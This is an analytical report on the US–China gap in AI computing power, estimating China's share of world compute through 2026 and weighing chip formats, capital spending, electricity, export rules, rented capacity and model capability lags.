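Every chip becomes twice as fast, so the B300 stays 1.7 times as fast as the H200 and twice as fast as the 950DT. Rubin's lead over the 950DT is also much smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Nvidia now lists Rubin's bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, 4.8 times the 950DT's. Earlier reports gave 22.

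Nvidia advertises the GB200 as 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference, but the advantage per dollar falls to 1.7 times after dividing out three factors identified by IFP. IFP attributes a factor of 2 to running the GB200 in FP4 and the H200 in FP8, 3.5 to comparing a well-connected Blackwell system with poorly connected H200s, and 2.5 to ignoring the H200's lower price. The networking adjustment is the most debatable, because it assumes that buyers could link H200s in larger groups than Nvidia currently supports. Industry experts told IFP that without such links, a Blackwell would deliver 2.5 to 5 times as much performance per dollar as an H200 for typical large mixture-of-experts models.

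FP4 circuits can help more with reading prompts, but only if the model's activations are in 4 bits as well as its weights. They could also help with writing text if developers found ways to read less data from memory. IFP cites DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the KV cache and so reduces the time the arithmetic circuits are idle. DeepSeek has since adopted a sparse version that also reduces the arithmetic, so IFP thinks Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed would probably still go largely unused.

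## Is the compute gap widening?

The gap in computing power between the United States and China is widening by most measures. Chinese companies held about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Under the projection below, their share falls to about 6 percent by the end of 2026, even though their total compute nearly doubles. Their best AI models are only about seven months behind the best US models on average, a much smaller lag than the compute gap suggests. There are only early signs that this lag is growing.

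### Four meanings of the gap

The gap can mean the ratio of installed compute, the absolute difference, the ratio of annual production, or the number of years China trails. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and triples its total every year, while China has 20 and doubles its total every year.

| Measure | Now | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute, US and China | 100 and 20 | 300 and 40 |
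| Ratio of installed compute | 5 | 7.5 |
| Absolute difference | 80 | 260 |
| Ratio of compute added in the past year | 6.7 | 10 |
| Years since the US had China's total | 1.5 | 1.8 |

China's compute doubles, yet its share of the two countries' total falls from 17 to 12 percent. The last row follows from the ratio and the speed at which the leader grows:

years behind = log(ratio) ÷ log(leader's growth factor per year)

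The ratio and the absolute difference can also move in opposite directions. If China instead quadrupled its compute to 80 units, the ratio would fall from 5 to 3.75, while the difference would grow from 80 to 220 units. A growing difference is therefore weak evidence that China is falling behind.

### China's share since 2023

Epoch AI reports that China's share of the compute it tracks has fallen over time, to just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Its other figures help estimate the earlier shares. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e, and that the world added 2.7 times as much that year as in 2024. The world total was therefore about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year earlier.

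China had legally bought about 217,000 H100e by the end of 2023, judging by the dates of the sales. Perhaps three quarters of the H20s arrived in 2024. Huawei had made about 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025. If the 800,000 chips it made in 2025 averaged two thirds of an H100 each, it made about 170,000 of those H100e before 2025.

| End of year | China, H100e | World, H100e | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
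| 2023 | 0.2–0.3 million | 1.7 million | 13–17% |
| 2024 | 0.55 million | 6.7 million | 8% |
| 2025 | 1.16 million | 20 million | 5.8% |

The 2023 share is the least certain because small rounding errors in the growth rates greatly affect that year's world total. The decline in China's share is clearer, since its compute doubled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Over roughly the same period, the five largest US hyperscalers raised their share from 63 to 71 percent, according to Epoch AI.

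Smuggling slowed the decline in China's share. When ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggled chips are included, the share fell from about 10 percent at the end of 2024 to 8 percent a year later.

Tao cites an IDC projection that China's AI compute will grow 39 percent a year, from 1,037 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 to 2,782 by 2028. The world's compute has recently been growing more than four times as fast.

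### The end of 2026

Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of new compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the world would add about 33 million H100e in 2026 and end the year with 53 million. The total would be 60 million if it tripled again, as Epoch AI suggested in May. The low case is 45 million, because about half of the compute Nvidia was expected to ship in 2026 comes from Rubin chips, and Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

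The starting point for China is the 1.8 million H100e that its companies held at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers. The central case assumes:

- about 1 million H100e of Chinese-made chips, close to IFP's October estimate of 986,000, which Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) reports
- the 100,000 or so H200s that Nvidia's sales suggest it delivered
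- 400,000 H100e of smuggled chips, about as much as in 2025

The high case puts Huawei at the top of Epoch AI's range, counts the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, and doubles the smuggling estimate. Each case for China below is paired with the world total that makes its result more extreme.

| Millions of H100e | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
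| Made in China in 2026 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| H200s | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Smuggled in 2026 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Held by Chinese companies, end of 2026 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| World total | 60 | 53 | 45 |
| China's share | 4.5% | 6.2% | 10.7% |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| China's share with rented chips | 6.2% | 8.5% | 14.4% |

A year earlier, the two shares were 9.1 and 14.2 percent. Both fall by at least 30 percent in the central case and rise only if nearly every assumption favors China. To keep 9.1 percent of a world total of 53 million H100e, China would have had to add 3 million in 2026, twice the central estimate.

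The high figure for rented chips allows for new data centers in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100e added between January and October at sites in Johor and Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. The November rule hardly affects the 2026 totals, because existing providers have until February to get licenses.

IFP's total for China at the end of 2026, including rented chips, is 4.6 million H100e, close to the 4.5 million here. The match is partly luck, because IFP counts fewer Chinese-made chips but includes 846,000 H100e of legal imports. That import figure would mean nearly 400,000 H100e arrived in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. ChinaTalk's newer model seems to imply a total of about 6 million, which would still be only 11 percent of the world total.

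US companies owned about 78 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. To estimate US compute in other years, the table below assumes the same share. For annual production, it compares Nvidia with Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025. Assuming an average of two H100e per chip, that is 9 million H100e, compared with about 530,000 for Huawei.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
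|---|---|---|
| Ratio of US to Chinese installed compute | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| Absolute difference | 14 million H100e | 38 million H100e |
| Ratio of Nvidia's to Huawei's annual production | 17 | 26 |
| Years by which China's installed compute trails | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Years by which Huawei's best chip trails | about 4 | about 4 |

Only the lag in chip technology is steady. Epoch AI expects it to remain at three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. The ratio of US to Chinese chip performance can still change while the lag stays constant, because it also depends on how much Nvidia improves its chips during those years.

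### Counting each chip at its fastest format

Counting every chip at its fastest native format, instead of in H100-equivalents, makes the gap larger but does not make it grow faster.

| Date | Newest chips | Nvidia's lead in FP8 | Lead in the fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | B300 and Ascend 910C | 6 | 18 |
| Late 2026 | Rubin and Ascend 950 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Early 2027 | Rubin and Ascend 960DT | 8.8 | about 9 |

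In FP8, Nvidia's lead nearly triples from 2025 to 2026. In each company's fastest format, the lead barely changes, because Huawei adds FP4 with the Ascend 950, while Nvidia moves from a chip that is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8 to one that is only twice as fast. The drop in Nvidia's lead in 2027 could be temporary, since the table does not include its next chip, Rubin Ultra.

Annual production shows a similar pattern. In the last row, the Ascend 910C counts at its actual 16-bit speed.

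| Way of counting | Nvidia's lead over Huawei, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | about 17 | 18 |
| H100e | about 17 | 26 |
| Fastest native format | about 60–75 | 37–56 |

The 2025 figures are rough. An average of two H100e per Nvidia chip implies that about 3 million of the 4.5 million were Blackwells, and the last row depends on how many of those were B300s. But the decline has a simple explanation, since Nvidia was selling millions of chips with FP4 in 2025 and Huawei had none.

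With the same adjustments, China's share of installed compute falls from about 6 percent at the end of 2025 to about 4 percent a year later. Both shares are lower than when measured in H100e, but the decline is again about a third. By this measure, Blackwell therefore caused a jump in the gap that Rubin does not repeat.

### What could change the direction

#### Capital spending

Chinese companies spend much less on data centers than US ones, but the spending gap is not clearly growing. Goldman Sachs projected that the five US hyperscalers would spend about $764 billion in 2026, roughly 7.5 times the $102 billion it projected for four large Chinese companies, according to Live Trading News.

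Other forecasts give similar figures for the US but different ones for China. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports that Moody's expects leading Chinese companies to spend $140 billion and six US companies to spend more than $785 billion. Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce of $830 billion for nine US and Chinese companies combined. Subtracting Goldman's $764 billion for the US companies would leave only $66 billion for the four Chinese ones. These forecasts put US spending at roughly 6 to 12 times Chinese spending.

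Moody's figures suggest that China's spending is growing about as fast as that of the US. Chinese companies spent $65 billion in 2025, and Moody's expects them to spend $165 billion in 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts US spending at $416 billion in 2025, $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027. On these figures, US spending is 6.4 times China's in 2025, 5.6 times in 2026 and 6.7 times in 2027.

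In the 2026 projection, US companies add about 26 million H100e and Chinese companies about 1.5 million, a ratio of 17, which suggests that the compute gap will widen. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that the gap would stay about the same size because the spending ratio was steady. But a dollar of US capital spending buys perhaps one and a half to three times as much new compute as a dollar of Chinese capital spending. The comparison is rough because some of the money on both sides goes to buildings and ordinary servers, but it fits the evidence that China is short of chips more than of money.

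Limited funds could still slow the growth of US computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they increasingly have to borrow. The forecasts Vanguard cites show spending leveling off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. Compute would keep growing as chips improve, but more slowly than now. Limited funds may also constrain Chinese companies, because the six leading Chinese AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

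#### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists a widening energy gap with China among the main constraints on US hardware leadership. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that the gap matters little for now, because industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and more power can't make up for a lack of chips and memory.

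The data center figures support Qian. ChinaTalk expects US data centers to reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026, more than twice SemiAnalysis's estimate of 24 gigawatts for China. At the H100's power use, the 3.3 million H100e in the central case would need only about 5 gigawatts. Ascend chips need more power for the same work, but even at three times the power, the total would be about 14 gigawatts.

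Power shortages could narrow the gap by leaving US chips idle. The US lead in running chips would stay at 8.6 times only if about half of the chips that US companies acquired in 2026 stayed switched off. If a quarter did, the ratio would still rise to about 10.5. A shortage that severe is unlikely in 2026, but electricity will matter more if US companies keep adding this much compute every year.

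#### H200 sales

Large-scale H200 sales are the most plausible way for China to regain share quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. In the central case, those chips would raise China's holdings to 6.3 million H100e, or about 12 percent of the world total.

Demand on that scale seems to exist. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk, but the US government returned the applications without acting on them. Beijing is restricting imports and Nvidia is not shipping, so a reversal would require both governments to change their policies.

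#### Overseas rental

Before the November rule, IFP expected Chinese companies' rented compute to grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Rented compute would have been the fastest-growing part of their supply and nearly a third of the expected total of 8.8 million H100e. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* adds that US-designed chips would have made up about 65 percent of that total. China's share of world compute would still have fallen. If new sales worldwide grow 2.5 times again, the world will have about 136 million H100e at the end of 2027, and 8.8 million is 6.5 percent of that. Without any rented chips, the share would be about 4.4 percent.

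ChinaTalk measures how much the rule delays China in reaching a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Rented chips supply about a third of that compute. Each 10 percent of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay at the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title therefore corresponds to stopping roughly half of the rented compute.

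The result depends on how many licenses the US government grants, how it interprets the exemption for recommender systems, and how much smuggling and disguised renting continues. One company, probably ByteDance, provides 69 percent of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites. If the government exempts much of that capacity as recommender compute, the delay could be far shorter.

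### Does the gap show in models?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This lag is the time since a US model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes it from a forward-looking lag, the time China will need to reach today's best US score. The forward-looking lag is a forecast, and it will be longer if Chinese progress slows.

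IFP asked how large the lag should be given the difference in compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* summarizes the reasoning:

1. The top US developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting chips rented abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months.
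3. The observed lead is about 6.5 months, so something gives Chinese developers back half of it.

By the formula for years behind, a 16-fold ratio equals 13 months only if the leader's effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for leading training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. The remaining factor of about three presumably comes from better algorithms. At that 13-fold growth rate, a lead of 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold advantage in compute. Chinese models are therefore about as good as one would expect if their developers had four times their actual compute.

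#### Why the lag is shorter than expected

IFP's explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model. Anthropic also blames distillation, along with loopholes in export controls, and says that ending both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models, but it reports distillation on a large scale. In September, it attributed 151 million exchanges with its models to a campaign by Alibaba.

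ChinaTalk thinks distillation is only part of the explanation. A developer a few months behind can buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of their original price, and it already knows which research ideas work. Epoch AI cites reasoning models, which several laboratories produced within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less computation. But Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers are enough for developers with little compute to keep up.

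Another possibility is that Chinese developers use their chips better, but ChinaTalk rejects this because labs with more compute can run more experiments and because Chinese efficiency improvements also spread to US companies. The AI Futures Project says China could compete with less total compute if it put more of it into one project. There is little sign that it has. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

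The observed lag may also understate the true lag, because Epoch AI dates models by public release and US developers often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the US lead for this reason, which would bring the lag to around nine months and leave less to explain.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Distillation probably matters most for near-term changes, because US companies can restrict it quickly. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But ChinaTalk notes that resellers still offer access to US models, and a coding model's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

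#### Is the lag growing?

A wider compute gap should lengthen the lag only slowly. By IFP's conversion, an increase in the compute ratio from 16 to 24 would add just under two months. If everyone's move from FP8 to FP4 increased US developers' advantage by a quarter, that would add about one month. Losing all the benefit of distillation would add six and a half months.

Users like the answers of the best US and Chinese models about equally. On Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better, the best US model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. On the usual Elo-type scale, this 39-point lead means that users would prefer the US model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford University's widely quoted finding that the gap had shrunk to 2.7 percent by March 2026, but a percentage of these scores means little because the scale has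 no natural zero. User votes are also a weaker test of the models than difficult coding or research.

More recent comparisons point to a steady or slightly growing lag. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Many of the leading open models are Chinese.

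Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, close to the long-run average lag. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The article suggests the lag could reach nine months. The 18-point gap is large, but it can't be compared directly with earlier gaps because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat.

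Zhipu has also postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. This is the most direct evidence that the shortage is slowing a Chinese developer, but it concerns only one company, and the report came within weeks of the new rental rule. The rule's full effect may appear only in models trained after February 2027, when the grace period for existing providers ends.
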